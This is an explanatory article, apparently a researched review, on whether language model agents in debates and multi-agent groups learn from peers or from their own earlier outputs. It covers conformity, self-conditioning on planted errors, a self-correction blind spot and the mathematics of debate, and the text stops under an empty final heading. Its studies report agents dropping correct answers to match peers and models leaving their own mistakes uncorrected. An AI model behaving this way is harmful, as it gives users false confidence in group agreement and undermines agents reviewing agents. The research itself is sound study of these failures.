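# Do language model agents learn from peers or mostly from their own prior outputs?

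## What counts as learning from a peer?

A language model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model produces text, the program acts on it (for example, by running code or searching the web), and the result goes back to the model for the next step. Developers increasingly run agents in groups whose members may debate a question, read shared notes, copy one another's methods or grade one another's work. An agent's *peer* is any other agent whose output it can read, whether or not the two run on the same model.

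*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with the help of a shared database. All of them ran an early version of the same Anthropic model. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that agents cooperate well when one can use another like a tool, sending a defined request and getting back a defined result, but stumble when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

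People who build groups of language model agents usually count on the members to correct one another. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) identifies this as the assumption behind widely used debate systems, where peer review is supposed to filter out hallucinations (fluent but false statements). If it does, a group's answer deserves more trust than a single agent's. But if the members only echo one another, their agreement adds confidence without adding evidence, which would also undermine the use of agents to review other agents.

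### How text reaches an agent

In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues define a language model agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the code that writes the prompts, calls the tools and tracks the task's progress. The model retains nothing between calls. They write it as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a, and each call starts from the same fixed parameters. Anything from an earlier step that should affect the next one has to go into the new prompt.

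In nearly all research on agent groups, the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed. Learning therefore means a change in behaviour caused by text in the agent's *context*, which is everything the model reads before it produces its next output. The context has a limited size, so many agents also have a *memory*, a file or database outside the model. The harness copies passages from memory into the context when they seem relevant. An agent's own earlier outputs also reach the model only when the harness copies them into the context.

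*Multi-agent debate* is the simplest form of exchange between agents. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses three copies of one model, and each agent first answers a question alone. In every later round, the harness gives each agent the question, its own previous response and the previous responses of the other two, and asks for a final answer. Other groups of agents include a *model judge*, a language model that scores or compares outputs. The judge's verdict may be added to an agent's context, or it may determine which agent's text the others see.

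An agent's own text and its peers' text both reach the model in its prompt, with little more than a label to tell them apart, but that label matters a good deal. Batra and colleagues swapped the response in the slot marked as the agent's own with the response in a peer's slot, without changing the wording of either. Across three small open-weight models, labeling a response as the agent's own raised the odds of the answer it supported over the rival answer by a factor of between two and almost four. Moving the slot to another place in the prompt had almost no effect.

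### Three sources of the next output

An agent's next output can draw on peer text, its own earlier text, and its *prior*. The prior is what the agent would do from its weights and fixed instructions alone, before reading anything it or its peers had written. It is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the transcript. If a peer wrote B and the agent then wrote B, a reader can't tell from the transcript whether the agent was likely to write B anyway.

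For peer text, we must also distinguish *exposure*, which is what an agent could read from a peer, from *influence*, which is the change in its behaviour that the reading caused. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases a formal measure of influence on this distinction. An agent can be influenced only by sources it has seen, but it may see many and respond to few. A diagram of who can read whom therefore gives an upper limit on how much agents in a group can learn from each other.

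Two copies of one model have the same prior, so their agreement is not evidence that either learned from the other. Suppose a model answers a question with option B 70% of the time and option A otherwise. Two copies that never communicate will still agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If the model gives B 90% of the time, they will agree with probability 0.82. Real groups start out even closer together. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o. Before any of them had read another's answer, all five gave the same answer to 79% of the questions, leaving 1,048 on which the copies disagreed.

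Using different models helps only to a limited extent, because different models also have *correlated errors*: they make the same mistakes more often than their separate error rates would predict. Two studies found such agreement among models that had not conversed with each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on the benchmark collection HELM. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For comparison, random picks among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Sharing a developer raised the 60% figure by only about two percentage points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

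The evidence for a shared prior is weaker in open-ended writing than in multiple-choice errors. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models and reported that they fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the responses and found one dominant image with a long tail of others. They also objected that the original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which makes any two answers to the same prompt look alike. They leave open whether models really are so uniform.

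### Four routes to the same answer

A small arithmetic question helps to separate the possibilities. How many zeros are at the end of 100!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 100? Each zero needs a factor of ten, which is two times five, and there are more than enough twos, so the answer is the number of factors of five. Twenty of the numbers are multiples of five, and an agent that stops counting there will answer 20 (answer A). But 25, 50, 75 and 100 each contain a second factor of five, so the correct answer is 24 (answer B). In this example, an agent answers A, reads a peer's answer B, and then answers B.

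The agent may have gained correct information. Its new answer depends on the extra fives that the peer pointed out, and a bad argument for 22 would not have changed the agent's answer.

It may have conformed. *Conformity* means changing an answer to match what peers said, whether or not they are right, so a conforming agent can still end up with the correct answer. This differs from learning because a conforming agent would have switched to 22 just as readily if its peers had said 22. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) borrows a distinction from social psychology between treating other people's answers as evidence and giving in to pressure. In its experiments, a model saw answers from six simulated peers without any reasons, so it could rely only on how many peers gave an answer and, in some versions, on a job title. Relying on the count is sometimes reasonable, because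 six answers are good evidence if six competent agents worked separately, though they are much weaker evidence if the agents share a prior and tend to fail together.

A third possibility is that the agent copied a useful method without understanding it. Suppose a peer counted the trailing zeros of 100! by writing "divide by 5, divide by 25, add the results", which correctly gives 24. If the agent uses the same recipe for 200!, it gets 40 + 8 = 48, but the right answer is 49 because 125 contains a third factor of five. An agent that understood the recipe would also have divided by 125. Copying without understanding can still help a group when something checks the result. In a formal proof, for example, a program checks every step, so an agent can safely build on a peer's lemma that it could not have proved itself. Without such a check, a copied method can fail without warning when the problem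 changes.

The explanation that an agent writes with its new answer may not show whether it understood its peers or just copied them, because the agent has often chosen the answer before writing the explanation. Batra and colleagues stopped agents right after they had read their peers' responses, before they had written any reasoning, and forced them to answer. Among agents that went on to change their answer, the forced answer already matched the final one in 49 to 65% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 13 to 35% for agents that changed their answer after reconsidering alone.

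Finally, the peer's message may have arrived by coincidence just as the agent took a second look, when it would have found the missing fives anyway.

### What else must be known

The transcript shows the same move from A to B in all four cases. Calling that move learning requires knowing that the peer's text caused it, that it was an improvement, and that the text's content contributed to it.

Showing that a peer caused an agent to change its answer requires a comparison with the same agent working alone. Hao and colleagues took the questions on which their five agents disagreed and gave each agent three separate second attempts from the same starting answer: one with no peer text, one with the peers' answers, and one with the peers' answers and reasons. Across 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question, 37% of the answers changed with no peer text. When the agents saw only their peers' answers,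 they changed 2,436 of their own, but in 55% of those cases the agent also changed its answer when working alone, though not always to the same one. The rate of change without peer text differed widely between models, at 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same benchmark.

Without this comparison, a useless exchange can look like a large improvement. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave 1,017 hard arithmetic word problems to the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One agent answering once was right 25.6% of the time. Ten agents that debated for three rounds and then voted were right 58.8% of the time. But ten agents that revised their answers alone and then voted reached 61.0%, and ten that read reasoning about unrelated problems reached 63.2%. Second attempts and voting are therefore enough to explain the gain seen with debate.

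Whether B was right is a separate question. In the study by Hao and colleagues, 960 changes met a strict test: the agent kept its answer when left alone and switched to a peer's answer when it saw one. Of these, 349 were corrections, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Out of every 100 changes agents made after seeing peers' answers, about 39 passed this test, including about 14 corrections. The 14 is a rough figure because the control was a single run and a model's answers vary from run to run. On another benchmark, three identical calls to GPT-4o with no peer text gave differing answers in 22% of comparisons. Some agents would therefore have switched between keeping and changing their answer if the control had been run again.

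An agent may be influenced by a peer's reasons or only by its answer. Batra and colleagues tested these two parts of the peers' messages separately. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone multiplied the odds of the peer's option against the agent's own by about 1.8. The reasons, with the final answer line removed, multiplied them by about 3.7 and accounted for 69% of the combined effect on the study's logarithmic scale. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further and removed every mention of an answer from correct and incorrect reasoning of equal length. Two other models still leaned more towards the right answer after the correct reasoning than after the incorrect reasoning.

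So the content of an argument has an effect beyond the answer attached to it. Learning requires this effect, but a model that followed every argument it read would show it too. Good reasons should also move agents more than bad ones do, and on this point the results from the GPT-4o groups are less encouraging. After adjustment for how many peers backed the agent's first answer, agents that started out wrong and had a peer with the right answer adopted it 33% of the time when they saw bare answers and 40% when they also saw reasons. Agents that started out right switched to a wrong answer 24% of the time with bare answers and 32% with reasons. Agents were somewhat more likely to accept a correction than to pick up an error, but seeing reasons raised both rates by about the same amount.

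The source of the peer's B also matters. In the opening round of a debate, every agent has worked alone, so a peer's B is at least a separate attempt at the question. From the second round of revision onwards, the peer may have taken B from a third agent or from the first agent's own earlier output.

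## How strongly does an agent's own earlier text steer it?

An agent usually sees its own earlier text because the harness copies its previous output into the next prompt. In a debate, a peer's message can also repeat the agent's earlier answer back to it.

### How output becomes input

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and adds it to the text. The model then uses this longer text to choose the next token, so a wrong number early in an answer affects the rest of it.

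The next prompt includes a history in which the agent's own outputs are labeled as assistant turns, while tool results and peers' messages have a different label. The history doesn't distinguish conclusions the model checked from guesses. After fifty steps, much of the prompt may be the agent's own writing, and an agent with a memory may read that writing again in later tasks.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, isolated this dependence with a simple counting task. The small model Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched off, received one record per message and had to begin each reply with the number of records so far. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then edited one of the model's own lines, at about step 100, to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and had not corrected it 16 to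 20 steps later. When every later message included the correct last count, all 20 runs returned to the true number within two steps. Adding one to the last number explains both the error-free counting and the uncorrected error.

### Does one error make the next more likely?

A count that stays wrong is a single mistake carried forward. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether mistakes in the history also make a model worse at new steps. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model got one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so only new errors lowered the score.

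If a model gets each turn right with a constant probability p, it completes t turns without a mistake with probability p^t. At p = 0.99, it has an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. The study tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

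The growing length of the prompt could explain that fall. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the history with an artificial one in the same format, varied the share of wrong answers in it, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every answer in the history is correct, any loss of accuracy since turn 1 comes from length. Accuracy at turn 100 dropped further as the share of planted errors rose. They use the term *self-conditioning* for the effect of a model's own earlier output, including its errors, on what it produces next.

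Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones, but they did not handle errors in those histories any better. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but got worse as more errors were planted. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from training, much of which consists of predicting the most likely continuation of a text. The most likely continuation of an error-filled history contains more errors, and larger models are better at predicting it.

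Two changes did help. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their working before each answer, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their working did not refer back to those answers. For Gemma 3 12B, which has no such mode, keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt also raised accuracy, and shorter windows worked better. This suits the task because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns, but agents usually need more of their history. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped less. The Gemma models improved at first, but the extra text used up their context, and the Qwen3 thinking models hardly changed.

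The evidence from realistic tasks is much weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated agent failures and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). They based these judgements on transcripts, with no comparison run, and an agent that keeps repeating a bad plan may have no better one.

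The controlled experiment also doesn't show whether it matters that the errors appear to be the model's own, because the researchers planted them only in the model's turns. Other people's errors seem to have a similar effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on hard science questions with wrong answers already in the context. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers, whether it appeared in the user's turns or the assistant's. To test whether authorship matters, an experiment would have to keep the text fixed and change only its apparent source.

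### Stubborn and deferential at once

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. A model chose between two latitudes for a city, then chose again. Before the second choice, the conversation showed either its first answer or "xx" in its place. The prompt also reported advice from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blank. The researchers invented this adviser, which let them control its answers. They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, which added no text to the conversation. Gemma 3 12B, the main model, answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions.

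| How often the final answer differed from the first | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All advice conditions together | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Opposing advice only | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Invented cities, with all latitudes in the prompt | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| First answer attributed to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

When the model received no advice and could see its first answer, it never changed that answer. If the first answer was hidden, still with no advice, the model gave a different one about 12% of the time by chance. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this gave the model no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this a *choice-supportive bias*, a term from research on human decisions.

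Simple copying doesn't explain the bias. In a separate test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its visible first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time and its real answer 8.8% of the time, so it was still using the question. The researchers used the invented cities to test whether the bias arises because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. The bias was just as large when the prompt contained all the relevant facts. It vanished only when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size.

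In the same experiment, Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, disagreeing advice moved Gemma's confidence on average 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes. In this example, that would lower its confidence from 80% to about 37% and reverse its choice. Agreeing advice moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should.

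Gemma becomes too confident when it can see its own earlier answer, and it lowers its confidence too much when advice disagrees with that answer. Its confidence was 0.21 higher than ideal when it saw its answer and got no advice, and 0.30 lower than ideal when its answer was hidden and the advice opposed it. When it saw its answer and the advice opposed it, the two errors largely cancelled, leaving its confidence 0.09 too high. Debating agents are usually in this last situation, since their prompts contain their own answers as well as their peers'. Agents that change their minds at a sensible rate in a debate may therefore still be making two large errors, and a prompt change that removes only one of them could make their judgement worse.

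GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-preview had the same bias towards a visible answer. Newer models seem to have less of it. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave models a position on a moral question, labelled as the model's own past judgement, the user's view or another AI's view. Models committed to the same position far more often when the prompt called it their own, and most of the effect came from the word "your". In the five newer models tested, the differences between sources were much smaller.

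### Mistakes that a model corrects only for others

A model that defends its own answers may also overlook its own mistakes. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same wrong text either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. A model typically objects when a user says that 1 + 1 is 3, but it may end its turn without correcting the error when its own reply begins with "The answer is 3". The errors ranged from slips in trivial questions to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

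Tsui defines the *blind spot* as one minus the ratio of the model's accuracy when the error is in its own turn to its accuracy when the error is in the user's. If a model reaches the right answer in 60 of 100 cases when the error is in the user's turn and in 21 of 100 when it is in its own, its blind spot is 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The ratio leaves out errors the model could not have fixed anyway. Across 14 open models without a reasoning mode, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

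Tsui traces the problem to training data. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly by training it on example answers, which are usually polished. In the ordinary instruction datasets that Tsui examined, the median example contained no marker of self-correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large datasets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples with such corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. The test problems were mathematical, but nearly all of the training examples were about other subjects, which suggests that the model learned a general habit of correcting itself.

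A second line of evidence comes from the internal activity of two small models. Tsui compared this activity when the models processed the same error in the two positions, and averaged the difference. Subtracting this average while a model processed an error in its own turn led it to correct more errors, and a random change of the same size generally did not. The models evidently represent whose turn a piece of text belongs to, and that representation affects whether they challenge the text.

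Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Qwen3-14B's accuracy without thinking mode rose from 12% to 87%, slightly above its score with thinking mode on. In training text, "Wait" tends to come before a second look, so a model that has just read the word is likely to recheck its work. Adding the word hardly changed the models' internal representation of whose turn it was, so it must work some other way.

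Tsui's 64.5% comes from planted errors, many of which the model would never have made, so it does not estimate how often deployed models miss their own mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as external text, the models caught 4.3 to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share they could have caught alone, but it is far below 64.5%.

It is also unclear whether authorship causes the blind spot. When an error is in the user's message, the model responds in a new turn, but when the error is in its own turn, the model is still in the middle of an answer. Tsui notes that the design cannot separate the effect of this difference from that of authorship. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, tested stated authorship more directly by showing 34 model versions wrong answers labelled either as their own or as another model's.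 Every version corrected every answer under both labels, so the test was too easy to reveal a small difference. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models flag errors more readily in claims presented as someone else's, mainly in standard instruction-tuned models that missed many errors to begin with. Telling a model to distrust itself helped less. This experiment had only 30 cases per setting and began with the faulty claim already located, which is often the hard part.

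Tsui suggests that groups of agents might avoid the blind spot, because one agent's output reaches the next as external text. But if a peer catches an error only because the error appears in a different part of the prompt, the first agent could have caught it by reading its own text in that position. Improvement after review by a copy of the same model is therefore weak evidence that the copy contributed anything of its own.

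### What happens when the model's replies are removed

If a model's earlier text misleads it, one remedy is to leave that text out. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, each 5 to 10 rounds long. Four models (Qwen3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.2 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1) generated new replies under five conditions: with the full history, with each earlier reply cut to one sentence, with only the latest exchange, with only the user's messages, and with no history. GPT-5 compared the results, and its quality judgments matched a human reader's in 74 of 80 sampled cases.

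Three of the four models replied as well, or nearly as well, when the full history was replaced with one-sentence summaries or cut to the latest exchange. Both versions used roughly an eighth of the context. Removing all of the assistant's replies lowered quality modestly overall, and only one model did about as well without them. Removing the user's messages too made the replies clearly worse. So much could be removed partly because 36.4% of later user messages were new requests that needed no history.

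In that main experiment, the earlier replies appeared in the conversation as the model's own, but they came from the chatbot the user had originally talked to. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model read replies it had written itself. In that version, the DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B did better without their earlier replies, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still produced better answers with them.

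Removing a model's earlier replies sometimes helps because they contain material that no longer applies. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one method of plotting data and later asked for another method. The model carried over a setting from its old code that was wrong for the new method, but it wrote correct code when the old code was removed. An automated check found such *context pollution* in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies, or 14.3%. When the researchers took 96 of the flagged cases, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new answers, the check flagged none of them.

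This rules out length as the main cause, but the drop to zero overstates how well the remedy works. The 96 cases were chosen because they contained errors. Some of those errors would probably have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the same history, but there is no such comparison to show how many.

### How much of this remains in reasoning models?

The failure to correct planted errors has faded more than the other effects described so far. Tsui found small or even negative blind spots in reasoning models, where a negative blind spot means that the model corrected errors in its own turn more often than errors in the user's. Models also give less special weight to their own past judgements than they used to. Wrong material in the context still influences them, and its effect doesn't seem to depend much on who wrote it.

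In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem and told them to check each before writing a new one. The drafts came from a few open models, so most of the models tested were reading another model's mistakes. Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on the harder problems of one contest after reading a single wrong draft. Stronger models lost much less, with drops over four contests of at most about six points for GPT-5 and about four for Gemini 3 Pro. Telling the models in the prompt that the draft was wrong did not restore accuracy on most benchmarks. In an arithmetic puzzle whose solutions can be compared step by step, the new attempts still resembled the failed draft more than attempts made from scratch did.

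GPT-OSS-20B also did worse when the text was its own. Its accuracy fell from round to round as it revised its previous solution, while a majority vote over separate attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew. Reasoning therefore doesn't always remove self-conditioning, although it did in the running-total task. The results probably differ because the models used the earlier text differently. The Qwen3 thinking models ignored their old totals and worked from the inputs, whereas a model revising a draft has to read it closely and may adopt its approach and its errors.

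A prompt to check again still helps reasoning models. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a long context makes them reason more briefly and check themselves less. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" at the end of their reasoning raised the accuracy of both models tested. It worked better when the researchers also removed the long context, so the reminder only partly made up for the context's effect.

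### When an agent needs its history

Some requests make no sense without the earlier replies. If a user writes "the second one is not working" after receiving a list of references, the model needs to see the list, though it may not need anything else. Serval's model could keep its count only because it could read its previous line. Keeping the record also matters for an agent that acts on the world, because the effects of a mistake remain even if the text describing it is deleted.

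Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured how cleaning up that record affects later work. They saved 319 moments at which an agent filling in a plan, such as a week of meals, had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, with the wrong value still in the plan. When a truthful note named the error and gave the correct value, 66% of upcoming entries ended up right, compared with 51% when the note was empty but the same length. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value lowered that share from 50% to 44%, even though the history now showed the right value, possibly because the entry looked finished. The note also came in the user's turn, and models may give more weight to corrections from outside. Other models had produced these histories, so the experiment,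 like most of this research, tested the effect of text placed in the agent's turns, not text the agent had written itself.

In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues changed the database as well as the agent's record of what it had done. After an agent wrote to the database, they either kept the write or undid it, and separately either kept the message confirming the write or replaced it with an error message. When the write was kept, agents completed 49% of tasks with the confirmation and 38% with the error message. When the write was undone, they completed 28% with the confirmation and 45% with the error message, because the confirmation led them to rely on a write that was no longer in the database.

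## What happens when debating agents disagree?

When the agents in a debate give different answers, each can keep its own, switch to a peer's, or give a new one. These choices determine whether the debate corrects mistakes or spreads them.

Most debates run for a fixed number of rounds and end in a vote, with the harness returning the most common answer. A fair test of debate is whether this vote is better than one taken after the opening round, before the agents had read one another's answers.

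### Belief as a set of counts

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, built a mathematical model of this process. It represents an agent's belief by a positive number for each possible answer, which works like a count of the evidence for that answer. If α_k is the count for answer k and there are K possible answers, the agent gives answer k with probability

α_k / (α_1 + α_2 + … + α_K).

In the earlier question about the zeros at the end of 100!, an agent might have a count of 3 for the right answer, 24, and a count of 2 for the wrong answer, 20. It would then answer 24 with probability 3/5, or 0.6. When it reads a peer's answer, it adds 1 to the count for that answer. If the peer wrote 24, the agent's probability of answering 24 rises to 4/6, or 0.667. An agent with counts of 30 and 20 also starts at 0.6, but the same message raises its probability only to 31/51, or 0.608, because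 its belief is firmer.

The counts are the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. The agent first draws a set of answer probabilities from this distribution and then uses them to draw an answer. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of each answer is the fraction above. The model includes this randomness because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Adding 1 for each answer follows from Bayes' rule if the agent treats every answer it reads as another draw from the same unknown probabilities.

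This is a big simplification. A peer's answer adds 1 to the count whether the peer wrote a careful proof or gave no reasons. Language models also don't store counts like these, so researchers have to estimate them from the answers.

### Following a peer or standing firm

The basic model gives an agent's own answer and a peer's answer the same weight, 1. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) replaces this with two separate weights, w_self and w_peer, to allow for agents that favour one or the other.

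They also defined two rates, both measured only where an agent and its peer disagreed in the previous round. The *conformity rate* is the share of these cases in which the agent's next answer matches the peer's previous one. The *obstinacy rate* is the share in which the agent repeats its own. The two can add up to less than 1, because the agent may give a third answer. In the model, with "total" standing for the sum of all the counts after the update, the rates are

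conformity = (α_peer + w_peer) / total

obstinacy = (α_self + w_self) / total.

Subtracting the second from the first splits the gap into two parts:

gap = [(α_peer − α_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / total.

The first part is the *belief difference*, which measures how much more the agent already believed the peer's answer than its own. The second is the *identity bias*, which depends only on whose answer it was.

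Suppose an agent has a count of 6 for its own answer and 4 for its peer's, and no other answer is possible. With a weight of 0.5 for itself and 1.5 for the peer, the counts become 6.5 and 5.5. With equal weights of 1, they become 7 and 5.

| Weights | Conformity | Obstinacy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self 0.5, peer 1.5 | 5.5/12 = 0.458 | 6.5/12 = 0.542 | −0.083 |
| Self 1, peer 1 | 5/12 = 0.417 | 7/12 = 0.583 | −0.167 |

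The difference between the two gaps, 0.083, is the *Identity Bias Coefficient*. It is positive when the agent favours the peer's answer because it came from the peer, and negative when the agent favours its own answer because it is its own. In this example the agent keeps its answer more often than it switches, but it switches more often than its beliefs justify. The conformity rate alone would not show this, since an agent that already believed more strongly in the peer's answer would be right to switch often.

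Choi and colleagues measured the coefficient by running each debate twice, once with labels marking which response was the agent's own and once without. An agent that can't tell the responses apart has no basis for weighting them differently. The subtraction is exact only if the weights add up to the same total in both runs, as they do in the example.

The model also predicts that the average gap without labels should be zero when all the agents are copies of one language model. In that case, an agent is as likely to hold A and read B as to hold B and read A, so the belief differences cancel out.

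### What happens without labels

Choi and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on four benchmarks: difficult science questions, medical questions, descriptions of everyday situations to complete, and arithmetic word problems. Each debate had five copies of one model, and each agent read one peer's response. The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, so the labels usually pushed agents towards their peers. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which leaned towards its own answers on the word problems and, very slightly, on the medical questions.

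The effect was largest for Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions. With labels, it took the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%, and the gap fell to 0.024. Most of the other gaps also came close to zero, as the model predicts, though three of the 20 still exceeded 0.1 in either direction.

This seems to conflict with Batra and colleagues' finding that agents favour whichever response the prompt calls their own, but the two studies used different models and prompts. Labels clearly matter in both, though the direction of their effect probably depends on the details. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model can give too much weight both to its visible first answer and to opposing advice, since a small change could determine which of these two large errors has the greater effect.

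Removing the labels makes agents switch less, which prevents some mistakes but also some corrections. Choi and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where one agent was right and the other wrong. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the rate at which right agents switched to a wrong answer fell by 64.3%, while the rate at which wrong agents switched to the right answer fell by only 14.9%. Harmful switches generally fell proportionally more than corrections across models and benchmarks, so much of the deference the labels caused evidently didn't help the group.

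Newer models may be less likely to change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 questions about political and social issues, using GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. In every type of group, agents ended with the option they had started with in more than 92% of comparisons. That figure includes agents that agreed from the beginning, so it isn't comparable with a conformity rate. But agents also rarely switched when directly challenged. In the two-agent debates, when both the peer's reply and the agent's own leaned towards disagreement, the agent switched options at most 3.1% of the time.

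The agents' comments about each other changed far more than their positions. Qian told agents to be friendly, neutral or hostile in each turn. Depending on the group, they reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71 to 96% of friendly replies and 10 to 19% of hostile ones. A transcript full of agreement or conflict can therefore come from agents whose answers never changed. However, these were opinion questions, and agents may change their answers more readily when a question has a right answer and they can discover an error.

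### Why debate may not improve the average belief

If agents switch in both directions, the question is whether the good switches outnumber the bad ones. *Debate or Vote* addresses this with a theorem about an agent's belief in the right answer, meaning its probability of giving that answer. The theorem assumes a symmetry condition, which is that the agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. Under this condition, the agent's expected belief after the round is the same as its belief before it. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*. One example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where each bet can win or lose but the expected amount stays the same.

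The proof is short. Let p be the agent's belief in the right answer and S the total of its counts, so that the count for the right answer is pS. The agent now reads n answers. By the symmetry condition, the expected number of right ones is np. Its new belief is

(pS + number of right answers read) / (S + n).

The denominator does not depend on the answers, so the expected new belief is (pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

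The agent with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one has a belief of 3/5, or 0.6, in the right answer. If it has one peer with the same belief, the peer gives the right answer with probability 0.6, which raises the agent's belief to 4/6, or 0.667. With probability 0.4 the peer gives the wrong answer, which lowers the agent's belief to 3/6, or 0.5. The agent's average belief after hearing the peer is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as before.

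A single debate can still leave a group nearly certain of the truth or of a mistake, because early answers add to the counts and make the same answers more likely later. The theorem implies only that these outcomes balance across debates. The symmetry condition holds for copies of one model that start with the same counts and all read the same answers, because their beliefs then stay identical.

Voting can improve accuracy even though debate does not. If five agents each have a 0.6 chance of being right and answer independently, the majority is right with probability 0.683. Debate leaves each agent's expected belief at 0.6 but makes the agents' answers depend on one another. In the extreme case where all five always end up with the same answer, the vote is right with probability 0.6, the same as a single agent.

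Voting requires the right answer to be the one agents are most likely to give. With two options and a belief of 0.4 in the right one, the same vote of five would be right only 31.7% of the time. Choi and colleagues also prove that if the right answer starts with any lead, the vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. When the lead is small, their general bound applies only to large groups (above 50 agents for two options at 0.6 and 0.4), so they derive a separate result for small groups.

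### Debate against a simple vote

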